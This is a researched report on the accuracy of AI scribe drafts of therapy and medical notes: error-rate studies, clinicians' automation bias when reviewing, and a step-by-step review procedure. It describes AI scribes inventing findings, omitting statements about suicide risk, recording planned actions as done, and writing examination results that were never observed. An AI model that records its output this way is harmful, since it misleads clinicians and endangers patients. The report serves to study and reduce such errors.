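Other clusters have obvious equivalents in therapy. One product repeatedly left out a diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. Drafts also recorded planned tests as complete, much as a therapy note might say that K. had rung her friend when she had only agreed to. The doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and two products recorded the splint as treatment given. All of these findings come from a single consultation, so they show that scribes can make K.'s "four nights" error but not how often.

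### Why the same notes can score 28% or 97%

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 judge again the 1,295 possible errors already proposed for 115 of the notes. A softer instruction told the model to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one.

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
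| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes are the same in every row, so two vendors with equally good software could truthfully report errors in 28% and 97% of their notes.

The researchers don't claim that either end of the range is the true rate. For a therapist, the softer instruction arguably better fits the purpose of reviewing a draft. K.'s therapist would want to correct "four full nights" before signing, even if someone trying hard to excuse the mistake could find a way.

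The small human check is consistent with this. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 findings, and a clinician not otherwise involved in the study upheld 12 of 12. They also reviewed 13 proposed errors that the models had rejected and judged all of them genuine. The strict models may have rejected many real errors. Alternatively, clinicians may tend to agree when shown a supposed error, since these two turned down only one of 46. They checked only 33 of the 618 findings, too few to tell which explanation is right.

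Under strict checking, the models upheld 24.6% of the proposed inventions but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. A model can search a transcript for any mention of nifedipine, but it has to judge whether a missing remark belonged in the note. This probably explains why omissions make up 23% of the errors in this count, compared with between 54% and 86% in several earlier studies with human reviewers. The judgement is even harder in therapy, because a good note leaves out most of what the client said.

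Reviewers can also disagree about inferences. K.'s draft describes her as "engaged", which nobody said aloud. A strict reviewer would call that unsupported, while a lenient one would accept it because she answers questions and agrees to a plan. Fox and colleagues cite research by Bhavik Vachhani and colleagues, a vendor's team, in which treating reasonable inferences as supported cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

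Some studies report errors per sentence and others per note, and the two rates can look very different for the same software. Elham Asgari and colleagues, in another study that Fox and colleagues cite, had doctors check almost 13,000 sentences in AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. If a note has thirty sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing something invented, about 36% of notes will contain at least one invention, which is close to the rate of one note in three. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower.

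### Physicians' ratings of their own drafts

Clinicians who were in the room can judge a draft without a transcript. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, to rate some of the drafts that an AI scribe wrote for them in July and August 2024. The physicians, none of them psychiatrists, rated 356 notes, typically about four hours after the visit.

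Omissions were the most common problem and affected 18% of the notes. The survey defined an omission as something the physician would have included if they had written the note themselves, which seems a sensible test for therapists too. Physicians found invented content in 11.5% of notes, and in 9.3% they found material from the visit that had been misused or misattributed. About two-thirds of the notes had no problem at all.

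Physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 notes, or 5.3%, they found an error they thought posed a serious risk. Nobody knows whether that rate holds in therapy, but if it did, a therapist with 25 sessions a week would receive a draft with an error that serious about once a week.

These figures probably undercount omissions, because a physician who has forgotten a remark won't notice that it's missing. The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for. Still, the 18% is close to the 15.4% of notes in which Fox and colleagues' models confirmed an omission, though the methods differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

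### Ontario's tests of 20 approved scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines a provincial programme through which therapists, doctors and nurses can buy approved AI scribes. Before approving any, the province's purchasing agency sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes.

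All 20 products the province approved made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented something, such as a therapy referral nobody had suggested or anxiety nobody had discussed. The most worrying result for therapists is that 17 of the 20 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

The products could pass because accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, with no minimum required, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Vendors also ran the recordings through their own software and submitted the notes with a signed statement that they hadn't edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario pointed out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times, presumably to submit the best result.

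Two recordings per product can't establish an error rate. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, also stressed that the errors arose in testing rather than in appointments with patients. That is true, but only partly reassuring, because the province later approved all 20 products. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. The programme did not require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed the notes, and the auditor recommended that the software require this confirmation.

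### AI reports of psychiatric interviews

The evidence closest to therapy comes from *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026), which used six simulated admission interviews at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. The interviewer wrote a report as if for a real patient, and an AI scribe called QUIXXS produced another from the recording. The researchers then compared both reports with the audio on 209 yes-or-no items, such as whether the patient used nicotine or had visual hallucinations.

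The human reports were correct on 94% of items and the AI reports on 78%. Most of the gap came from omissions. AI reports omitted 33.5 items on average, while human reports omitted about six. The AI reports also contained more unsupported items, 13 compared with seven, but with only six interviews that difference could be due to chance.

Results varied widely by topic. QUIXXS made no errors on family history, where the facts are simple and patients state them outright. It scored 74% on psychopathology (the signs and symptoms of mental disorder), compared with 96% for the human reports.

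One patient was tired of life and had passive wishes to die but, according to the human report, no suicidal thoughts or plans. The AI report included the sentence "Suicidality is present." K.'s draft has the opposite error, but both drafts wrongly replace a graded answer with a yes or a no. The AI report on this patient also listed hallucinations, mistrust and obsessive thoughts, none of which the researchers accepted as correct.

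Some errors began with a single misheard word. A patient said that her relationship had ended five or six months earlier, but the transcript had "years", which hid the link between the break-up and her depression. Another patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a concentration test, but the software recorded only three of the five letters, so he appeared to have failed.

Six interviews with people playing patients are weak evidence for any percentage. QUIXXS was also still in development and used GPT-4, now an old model, so current scribes may do better. The poor results are somewhat more believable because the authors' affiliations include Amnexis, which makes QUIXXS.

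Clinicians in Norway rated AI notes more favourably. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (Engan, Landstad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 psychologists and 18 physicians who had used a scribe for about a month. Each rated one AI note, and the average score was 4.3 out of 5. Comprehensibility scored highest, at 4.6, and thoroughness lowest, at 3.9. A few clinicians complained that notes were incomplete or lacked detail about how patients' illness, state of mind and circumstances affected one another. Clinicians can judge comprehensibility from the note alone but have to remember the session to judge thoroughness, so the true gap between the two may be wider than the gap in scores.

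Language models can also distort psychiatric material when no speech recognition is involved. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026) examines psychiatrists' notes that GPT-3.5, another old model, rewrote in plain language for patients. Where a psychiatrist had written "No suicidality", the model wrote that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". The model's wording is narrower, because suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour. In another note, a patient found it hard to set boundaries with her mother, but the model wrote that her father was the one who found this hard.

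The researchers counted 134 errors in 20 rewritten notes, and 19 of the 20 contained speculation. The three psychiatrists who counted them agreed only weakly on what was an error. A therapist and a supervisor reviewing K.'s draft together might disagree just as much.

### What a transcript leaves out of a mental status examination

Many psychiatric notes and intake evaluations include a mental status examination, the clinician's description of the client during the session. It usually covers appearance, behaviour, speech, mood, affect (the emotion the client shows, as opposed to the mood they report), thinking, perception, memory and insight.

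A transcript contains some of this. A reader can learn something about K.'s thoughts from her answer about Sunday, and a memory test done aloud leaves a record. But an audio recording doesn't capture clothing, eye contact, restlessness or facial expression. It does capture tone, speed and volume, but the software drops them when it turns speech into plain text, so "I'm fine" reads the same whether the client said it brightly or through tears.

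The missing observations are more dangerous when the draft fills in those headings anyway instead of leaving them blank. Bokhari and colleagues report that one of the psychiatrists in the Dubai simulation saw a draft that described a patient's affect as "euphoric" when it wasn't. The count of 565 notes found a similar problem in general medicine. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations after telephone calls, including one call in which the doctor had said aloud that an examination wasn't possible.

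Some therapists notice the loss, as Paul Boyer did at Kaiser Permanente. A psychiatrist in Dubai began compensating for it by describing behaviour out loud, telling one patient, "I can see that you're fidgeting while you're sitting right now."

That may work for fidgeting. With K., a comment about her looking at the floor would break a silence that the therapist might have good reason to keep. Some therapists would make the comment anyway, as part of the therapy. Others would be changing the session only so that the microphone picks up the observation, and they would do better to add it to the note afterwards.

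A scribe might, however, help clinicians notice things it can't record. An actor who played a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder in Dubai thought that psychiatrists noticed the patient picking at clothes sooner when they weren't typing. But the AI-assisted consultations always came second, so the psychiatrists may have had more practice by then.

### The errors that matter most in therapy

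In the California pilot, a draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own, and physicians rated the error's severity two out of five. A couples therapist might well rate it higher, because severity depends on what later readers will do with the note. In therapy notes, four subjects deserve the most scrutiny.

The first errors a reviewer should look for are those about suicide risk. If K.'s next clinician reads "Denies suicidal ideation", they have less reason to ask about Sundays. The opposite error, wrongly recording "Suicidality is present", may lead to an emergency assessment the client doesn't need and make them less frank with the next person who asks. The omission of "I wouldn't do anything" matters too, because a clinician judging risk wants to know about intent as well as thoughts.

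Notes on disclosures of abuse can contain nearly every kind of error at once. Suppose a client says, "He hit me. Well, he pushed me. It was years ago." A draft reading "Client reports that her partner hits her" gets the act and the time wrong, and if "he" was her father, it also identifies the wrong person. American therapists generally have to report suspected child abuse, so a mistake about who did what, or when, could prompt an unnecessary report or hide the need for one. Retractions also need more care here than with K.'s sleep. When K. changes four nights to three, she is correcting herself, and the note needs only the corrected number. A client who takes back an account of abuse may be correcting it or frightened, so the therapist may want both statements in the record.

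Other people in the client's life appear in the note without having agreed to the recording. K.'s sister can't correct mistakes about her in the note and will probably never see it. Scribes have particular trouble with relatives. In the count of 565 notes, one draft attributed a maternal grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. Such errors are easy to make in therapy, where a client can refer to a sister, a mother and a friend as "she" within a minute.

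Diagnoses tend to stay in the record after a session, so the anxiety that AI scribes falsely recorded in Ontario's tests and the hallucinations in the Charité report could each influence what another clinician expects to find. Clients also use diagnostic terms loosely. If a client says, "My sister says I'm bipolar," an AI draft could wrongly record a history of bipolar disorder.

### How clinicians' own notes compare

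Clinicians make mistakes in their own notes too. The Charité's human-written reports each contained about seven items that the audio didn't support. For one interview, the human-written report wrongly stated that a patient had remembered all three words in a memory test, while the AI report was correct.

Even so, the comparisons so far favour people. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes in their study, but they describe a larger comparison by Ashok Reddy and colleagues, in which thirty raters judged notes on five standard primary care cases without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Notes from eleven AI scribes scored below those from eighteen human note-takers on every aspect of quality. Fox and colleagues also cite a study by a vendor's researchers, Erin Palm and colleagues, who found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes on the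 same visits. Fox and colleagues suspect that the test flagged a fifth of the physicians' notes partly because it was strict. But the researchers applied the same test to both sets of notes, and the vendor had reason to hope for a better result.

These comparisons may overstate the humans' accuracy, because they knew they were taking part in a study. A therapist who writes up six sessions at the end of the day may forget more, and nobody appears to have measured how accurate ordinary therapy notes are. Doing so would require recordings, which therapists without a scribe rarely make.

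The two ways of writing a note probably also produce different errors. K.'s therapist, writing from memory that evening, could easily have written four nights instead of three, or forgotten the sleep diary. The therapist is unlikely to have invented a grounding exercise, unless they copied it from an earlier note. They would also probably have recorded K.'s answer about Sunday, because they remembered her suicidal thoughts from a month before and had deliberately asked about them.

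## Why reviewers miss errors in AI drafts

A therapist reviewing the scribe's draft of K.'s note reads a statement such as "Denies suicidal ideation" and only has to decide whether to object, whereas writing the note from memory would mean recalling what happened in the session. In experiments, clinicians often let wrong statements stand, including ones they knew enough to correct. K.'s therapist may do better than those clinicians, because most of the experiments tested physicians and none gave a therapist a draft of their own session.

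### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using software that advises them. The early work on cockpits distinguished two mistakes. A pilot could follow a wrong instruction from the computer, or could overlook a problem because the computer raised no alarm. A therapist reviewing K.'s draft can make the first mistake by leaving "Denies suicidal ideation" in place, and the second by forgetting "I wouldn't do anything" because the draft has no line about intent.

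Complacency means checking a system less because it is usually right. In a 1993 laboratory study, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. The volunteers caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A therapist whose last forty drafts were fine has some reason to skim the next one, and skimming usually does no harm.

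Anchoring means judging from a starting point and moving too little away from it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974 by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, then asking what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. With an AI scribe, the starting point is the draft. K.'s therapist might change "Denies suicidal ideation" to "Denies active suicidal ideation" and think the line is now right. Starting from a blank page, the same therapist would more likely have written that the suicidal thoughts came back on Sunday.

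Anchoring differs from complacency, in which the therapist hasn't really read the draft. An anchored therapist has read it carefully, but their judgment still ends up too close to it, so telling therapists to read more carefully may do little about anchoring.

Reviewers can also anchor on a draft written by a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers significantly less accurate under either label. If a trainee had sat in on K.'s session and drafted the same note, the therapist might have missed the same errors. Research on whether people trust machines more than colleagues is unsettled, and one study the paper cites found that people judged machine experts more harshly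 than human experts with the same error rate. Some therapists who find an invented grounding exercise in an AI scribe's draft will presumably read the next few drafts much more closely.

### K.'s draft at six in the evening

Suppose K. comes at 10 a.m. and the therapist sees five more clients before opening the draft at 6 p.m. By then the therapist remembers that K. was sleeping better and that Sunday had been hard, but probably not the exact words. "Four full nights" and "taking sertraline as prescribed" both fit that memory and sound like something K. might have said.

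Reading the draft can also change what the therapist remembers. In the 1970s, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car accident, then asked them a question that mentioned a yield sign where the slides had shown a stop sign. Many later picked the yield sign as the one they had seen. A therapist who reads that they led K. in a grounding exercise may half remember doing so, particularly if they led another client in one that day. This is an inference from laboratory work, but it would be a serious problem for review, because a therapist who doesn't open the transcript can check the draft only against memory.

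The style of an AI draft can make its errors harder to notice. A therapist's own rushed note tends to look rushed where their memory failed, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured text makes automation bias more likely, though the studies it found didn't test this directly. Elsayed (2026), in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, writes that clinicians review a note less deeply when it looks "good enough" and their workload leaves them little time. That paper synthesizes earlier literature and doesn't measure the effect.

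People also defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on AI in medical education. To check "taking sertraline as prescribed," the therapist has to find a two-word answer in the transcript of a whole session, while accepting the line takes no time. If the vendor has deleted the audio and the product shows no transcript, the therapist can check the line only by asking K. next week.

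*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dental and medical notes, points out that omissions are even harder to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is missing.

AI checkers also have trouble noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took checked medical notes, removed a fact from some copies, and added or altered one in others. They then asked AI models to judge the copies against the transcripts, using eight different designs. The models scored copies with added or altered content below the intact note 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For copies with a missing fact, the figure was only 50% to 63%, where chance would give 50%. A practice that buys an ordinary AI checker as a second reader can't rely on it to find what K.'s therapist forgot.

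The interface where a therapist reads the draft may make errors easier or harder to see, but buyers have little evidence to judge this by. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) says that few scribe vendors provide systematic evidence on how clinicians detect errors in the interface. One author works for Suki, a scribe vendor, which makes the admission more credible.

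### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

The closest experiment to reviewing a scribe's draft used replies to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the results. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 simulated messages, each with an AI-generated reply they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors.

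On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four, and each error was missed by at least 13. Afterwards, 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy. The questions covered all 18 drafts, 14 of which were sound, so these answers are more reasonable than they seem. But they still show that a clinician's confidence in a tool is a poor measure of how well that clinician has checked it.

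Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One reply had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty replies unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the reply, perhaps to soften the tone or add a greeting, but left the error in.

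Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, which is complacency in the sense used in the 1993 study. They also mention burnout and the tendency to assume the software's answer matches one's own. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies, because all 20 worked from drafts.

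The physicians' results on omissions are more encouraging than those from the tests on AI models. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, and infer that trouble noticing missing content is more characteristic of machine judges than of review in general. That inference may not apply to therapy notes. A physician reading about a sick child has the symptoms on the screen and can tell from medical knowledge that the reply lacks a warning. K.'s therapist has to remember or look up what K. said about Sunday, because clinical knowledge can't supply it.

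### Wrong advice in trials with physicians

Biro and colleagues' two-thirds figure is rough because they planted only four errors, but studies of diagnosis suggest a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

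| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misjudged most cases where the suggestion was wrong. The share of wrong suggestions, 30%, happens to be close to the share of faulty notes in the count of three scribes. But a suggested category on a mammogram is a more direct instruction than a sentence in a note, and a radiologist has nothing like a therapist's memory of the session to check it against.

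Some clinicians might do better if they knew more about how AI goes wrong. The 44 physicians in Pakistan who took part in the randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* should have known this, because they had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unmodified recommendations, while for the other half the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

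Physicians with unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered recommendations scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The gap in naming the right diagnosis first was 18 points. If the score averages all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the gap on the three with faulty advice was around 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to use them.

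The comparison group also had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians with faulty advice did worse than physicians with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that tested this with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, but incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below what the participants achieved without it. The problem has persisted since ChatGPT-4o. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians in which warnings beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points. The warnings could hardly have done this if the physicians had already been spotting the planted errors.

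### Therapists who saw the AI's rating first

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten licensed therapists who audit intake evaluations at Headway, an American company with a network of 80,000 mental health providers. The therapists checked other clinicians' notes, rather than AI drafts, against 13 criteria, such as whether the note covered trauma history, and marked each criterion as passed or failed. From August 2025, they also saw a pass or fail from Claude Sonnet 4, with a short explanation, before making their own decision.

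The researchers compared 9,711 notes from the four months before the change with 2,677 from the two months after it. The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but individual shifts ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 35%. The paper describes these as changes in each auditor's pass rate, but ten figures, one per auditor, couldn't span that range with the reported standard deviation of about 10%. They must be individual auditors' shifts on single criteria.

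Pass rates shifted substantially only on criteria where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time, and hardly changed where agreement was lower. Auditors passed more notes for trauma history, self-harm history and harm to others, and fewer for having an evidence-based treatment plan.

Auditors would show this pattern if they deferred to the software, but also if it correctly alerted them to something. McLeod and colleagues give the example of trauma history, which clinicians may mention in several parts of a note and a tired auditor could easily overlook. Nobody independently judged which ratings were right, so the study can't show whether the auditors became more or less accurate. The difference matters because if the AI wrongly passes an intake evaluation in which the clinician never asked about self-harm, and the auditor defers to it, neither reviewer catches the omission.

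The study also had no comparison group, so the notes themselves may have changed between spring and autumn. Headway staff co-wrote it and have an interest in the tool's success, although the finding that the AI may sway auditors is unfavorable to the tool. The average review time fell by only about 43 seconds a note, from 8.77 minutes to 8.06, so the auditors evidently hadn't stopped reading. If the AI did sway them, anchoring is a better explanation than complacency.

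At most, the study shows that therapists' judgements of a clinical note change, sometimes substantially, when they see software's answer first. The therapists who audited notes in the study had at least three years of clinical practice and had passed a test of agreement with expert ratings. Therapists who review notes alone in private practice usually have not been tested this way.

### How many errors reach the signed record

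The residual error rate is the share of signed notes that still contain an error after review. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

**residual error rate = share of faulty drafts × share of faulty drafts missed**

If 31.3% of drafts are faulty and reviewers miss two thirds of those, about 21 of every 100 signed notes would be faulty. A therapist with 25 sessions a week would sign about five faulty notes in that time.

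The 31.3% comes from scribes' notes on medical consultations and the two thirds from physicians editing replies to messages, so neither figure comes from therapy. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate that assumes therapists' drafts are as faulty as those notes and that therapists review drafts as the physicians did. Other published figures give very different results.

| Share of drafts that are faulty | Share of those missed | Signed notes with an error, per 100 |
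| --- | --- | --- |
| 31.3%, the strict count | Two thirds, as with the messages | 21 |
| 24.8%, leaving out invented identities and dates | Two thirds | 17 |
| 96.5%, the lenient count in a sample of the same notes | Two thirds | 64 |
| 31.3%, the strict count | 12%, as with speech recognition | 4 |

*For the record*, the source for the last row, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, or to about 12% of the original figure. This is the best result for reviewers in any of these sources. But speech recognition tends to fail by producing a wrong word, which often turns the sentence into nonsense. An AI draft can contain a false statement that makes perfect sense, such as "Denies suicidal ideation", and reviewers may be less likely to notice it.

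A vendor's preprint by Bergman and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues describe in their count of scribe errors, comes closer to reviewing a scribe's note. It covered 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If all the software's findings were real, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes, slightly more than the estimate of two thirds for the physicians reviewing messages. They missed far fewer if many of the findings were false alarms or trivial.

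The formula also assumes that a faulty draft has one error, which the reviewer either catches or misses. In the count of three scribes, the faulty notes had about 1.5 distinct errors each. A reviewer who catches each error one time in three, independently of the others, will catch both errors in a two-error draft only one time in nine. K.'s draft has six errors. Her therapist could correct the ones about sertraline, the number of nights and drinking, reasonably feel they had reviewed the note thoroughly, and still sign a false statement about suicide risk.

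Reviewers miss a larger share of faulty drafts as the software improves, because they grow complacent. Suppose a vendor halves the share of faulty drafts, from 31.3% to just under 16%, and therapists start missing 80% of them instead of two thirds. The number of notes still faulty after review falls from 21 in 100 to about 13, but a buyer relying on the vendor's figures would have expected 10. The new software is still an improvement in this example, although each remaining error is more likely to end up in the record.

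### Does it help to have been in the room?

K.'s therapist heard K. speak, which gives them an advantage over nearly everyone in these experiments. The radiologists had never seen the patients, and the physicians in Baltimore and Washington were answering messages from fictional patients. The therapist also knows K.'s history, and would notice at once if the draft said she was still with the husband she has just left or mentioned a brother she doesn't have.

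The University of California physicians who rated their own AI drafts offer some support for this. They reported problems, including omissions, about as often as the AI models did in the count of three scribes, so people who were present can evidently notice missing content when asked to look for it. But the survey asked them specifically about omissions and invented content, and nobody compared their notes with a recording, so the share they missed is unknown. Therapists reviewing drafts at the end of the day want to go home, and they have no questionnaire prompting them to look for these errors.

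Two other trials suggest that clinicians can keep their independence. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI system's responses, and the paper says that cardiologists overseeing the system identified hallucinations most of the time. The 6.5% figure may leave out hallucinations the cardiologists overlooked. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that specialists were copying an AI's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The consultations were real, which strengthens the result. But the similarity of the notes doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment, and signing a finished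 draft takes much less independence than writing a note after reading one.

Conducting the conversation oneself doesn't entirely prevent overreliance on AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a signal of overreliance even though the physicians interviewed the patients themselves while an AI offered diagnostic suggestions.

The advantage of having been present probably depends on what the therapist was paying attention to. K.'s therapist deliberately asked about suicidal thoughts, so they are much more likely to remember her answer than whether she said three nights or four. If so, having been present helps most with catching some of the most serious errors, and the residual rate for serious errors may be well below 21 in 100. This is the best argument for trusting therapists' review, and it is a good one when the therapist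 reads the note within the hour.

The therapist's memory of a session weakens with each client who follows. After five more sessions, perhaps including one with another client who has passing suicidal thoughts, the therapist may remember asking about such thoughts but be unsure who gave which answer. Memory is also less reliable for details that seemed unimportant at the time. K.'s saying that she takes her medication "most days" matters little in week seven, but it matters a great deal if a psychiatrist reads in week twelve that she has been taking the full dose and increases the dose.

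Some reviewers did not attend the sessions, such as a supervisor who signs an associate's notes or the colleague whom Illinois allows to review K.'s trend report. They can check the draft against the transcript, if one exists, or against their knowledge of what such notes usually contain. The 20 physicians with their 18 messages are a fair comparison for these reviewers.

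## How to review one drafted note

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for reviewing AI-drafted therapy notes. The eight steps below combine published guidance with inferences from research on memory and automation bias. Three publications supply most of the guidance. Kuhn, who works in a hospital's behavioural health service, recommends a final "Check" stage in which clinicians look for the errors that AI scribes predictably make. Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* on behalf of a work group of the American Psychological Association's psychotherapy division, though their advice is not the association's policy. Haimovich and Fazel (2026) are gynaecologists, but *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* lists items that any clinician should verify before signing.

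| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Write down the key facts before opening the draft | Inference from a general principle in Cooper and colleagues |
| 2. Review the same day | Inference from research on memory |
| 3. Check high-risk items first | Haimovich and Fazel for several of the items; inference for the order |
| 4. Look for omissions with a list | Kuhn for the check; inference for the list |
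| 5. Check every quotation, diagnosis, risk statement and examination finding | Kuhn for findings, attribution and certainty; inference for the rest |
| 6. Remove what the record does not need | Kuhn for wordiness; inference for private details |
| 7. Confirm which version the system has saved | Inference from vendors' instructions |
| 8. Sign | Cooper and colleagues, who put review before entry in the record |

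### Before opening the draft

K.'s therapist could write this in the few minutes before the next client:

> Sleep better, 3 nights. Sertraline most days. Thoughts back "a bit" Sunday, "not like before", wouldn't do anything. Long pause, looked at floor. No drinking. Sleep diary, ring friend Sundays.

Writing down the session from memory before opening the draft takes about a minute, and reading the draft later can't change that record. A therapist who reads "Denies suicidal ideation" in the draft first may then remember the session that way. Cooper and colleagues recommend reasoning independently before consulting AI whenever feasible. They argue that knowing about AI's faults isn't enough protection, and cite the trial in Pakistan with physicians trained in AI.

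The jotted facts also preserve a nonverbal cue, K.'s look at the floor. The vendor Suki said in answers published by the American Psychiatric Association that its product does not currently detect emotional or nonverbal cues. The association says on its page *AI Scribe Tools* that it has not verified vendors' answers, but a vendor has little reason to invent a limitation.

Reviewing a note at six in the evening is much safer if the therapist has already written down the key facts, but their memory of any other details will still fade. Some products also set a deadline. SimplePractice, which sells practice-management software to therapists, deletes the transcript and the draft if the therapist hasn't signed the note within seven days.

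### Checking what is there and what is missing

The therapist should start with the items that could do the most harm, while their attention is fresh and before anyone interrupts. Haimovich and Fazel list medications, doses, allergies, negation, laterality, and the assessment and plan. Negation includes K.'s "Denies". Laterality (left or right) matters to a surgeon, and the nearest equivalent in therapy is who did what to whom. The therapist should add suicide risk, harm to others and abuse to that list.

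These checks are necessary even when nobody mentioned risk in the session. ClearHealthCosts (2025), a health news site, reported a forum post by a therapist on the online platform Alma. The therapist complained that Alma's note program had recorded past child sexual abuse and a medical condition, neither of which the client had experienced. One post can't show how often this happens, but a therapist who skipped the risk lines after an uneventful session would have signed that note. Alma said it was working to correct such errors (ClearHealthCosts, 2026).

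Since an omission leaves nothing in the draft to check, the therapist needs a list, made up of the key facts and a few fixed headings:

- suicidal thoughts, intent, plan and access to means
- medication as the client actually takes it
- alcohol and drugs
- disclosures and major events
- what the therapist did and observed
- what the client agreed to do

K.'s therapist would see that the key facts include "wouldn't do anything" but the draft has nothing about intent. The headings may also reveal a gap in the session itself. If the therapist never asked K. whether she had thought of a method, the therapist can't write that K. denied having one, but can ask her later.

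The therapist next checks every quotation, diagnosis, risk statement and examination finding, because other clinicians tend to treat these as evidence. Readers especially expect quotation marks to contain the client's exact words. If a transcript exists, the therapist can search it for "Sunday" or "sertraline" and read on until the subject changes, in case K. corrected herself. Four or five searches take far less time than reading fifty minutes of conversation. Cooper and colleagues recommend that tools link their output to the passage it came from, which would make this check even faster.

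Comparing the note with the transcript won't catch every error. If the software transcribed "months" as "years", the note and the transcript will agree and both will be wrong. When the transcript contradicts the therapist's clear memory, the therapist should ask the client rather than assume that either is right. For examination findings such as mood or eye contact, the therapist's observation is the only good check.

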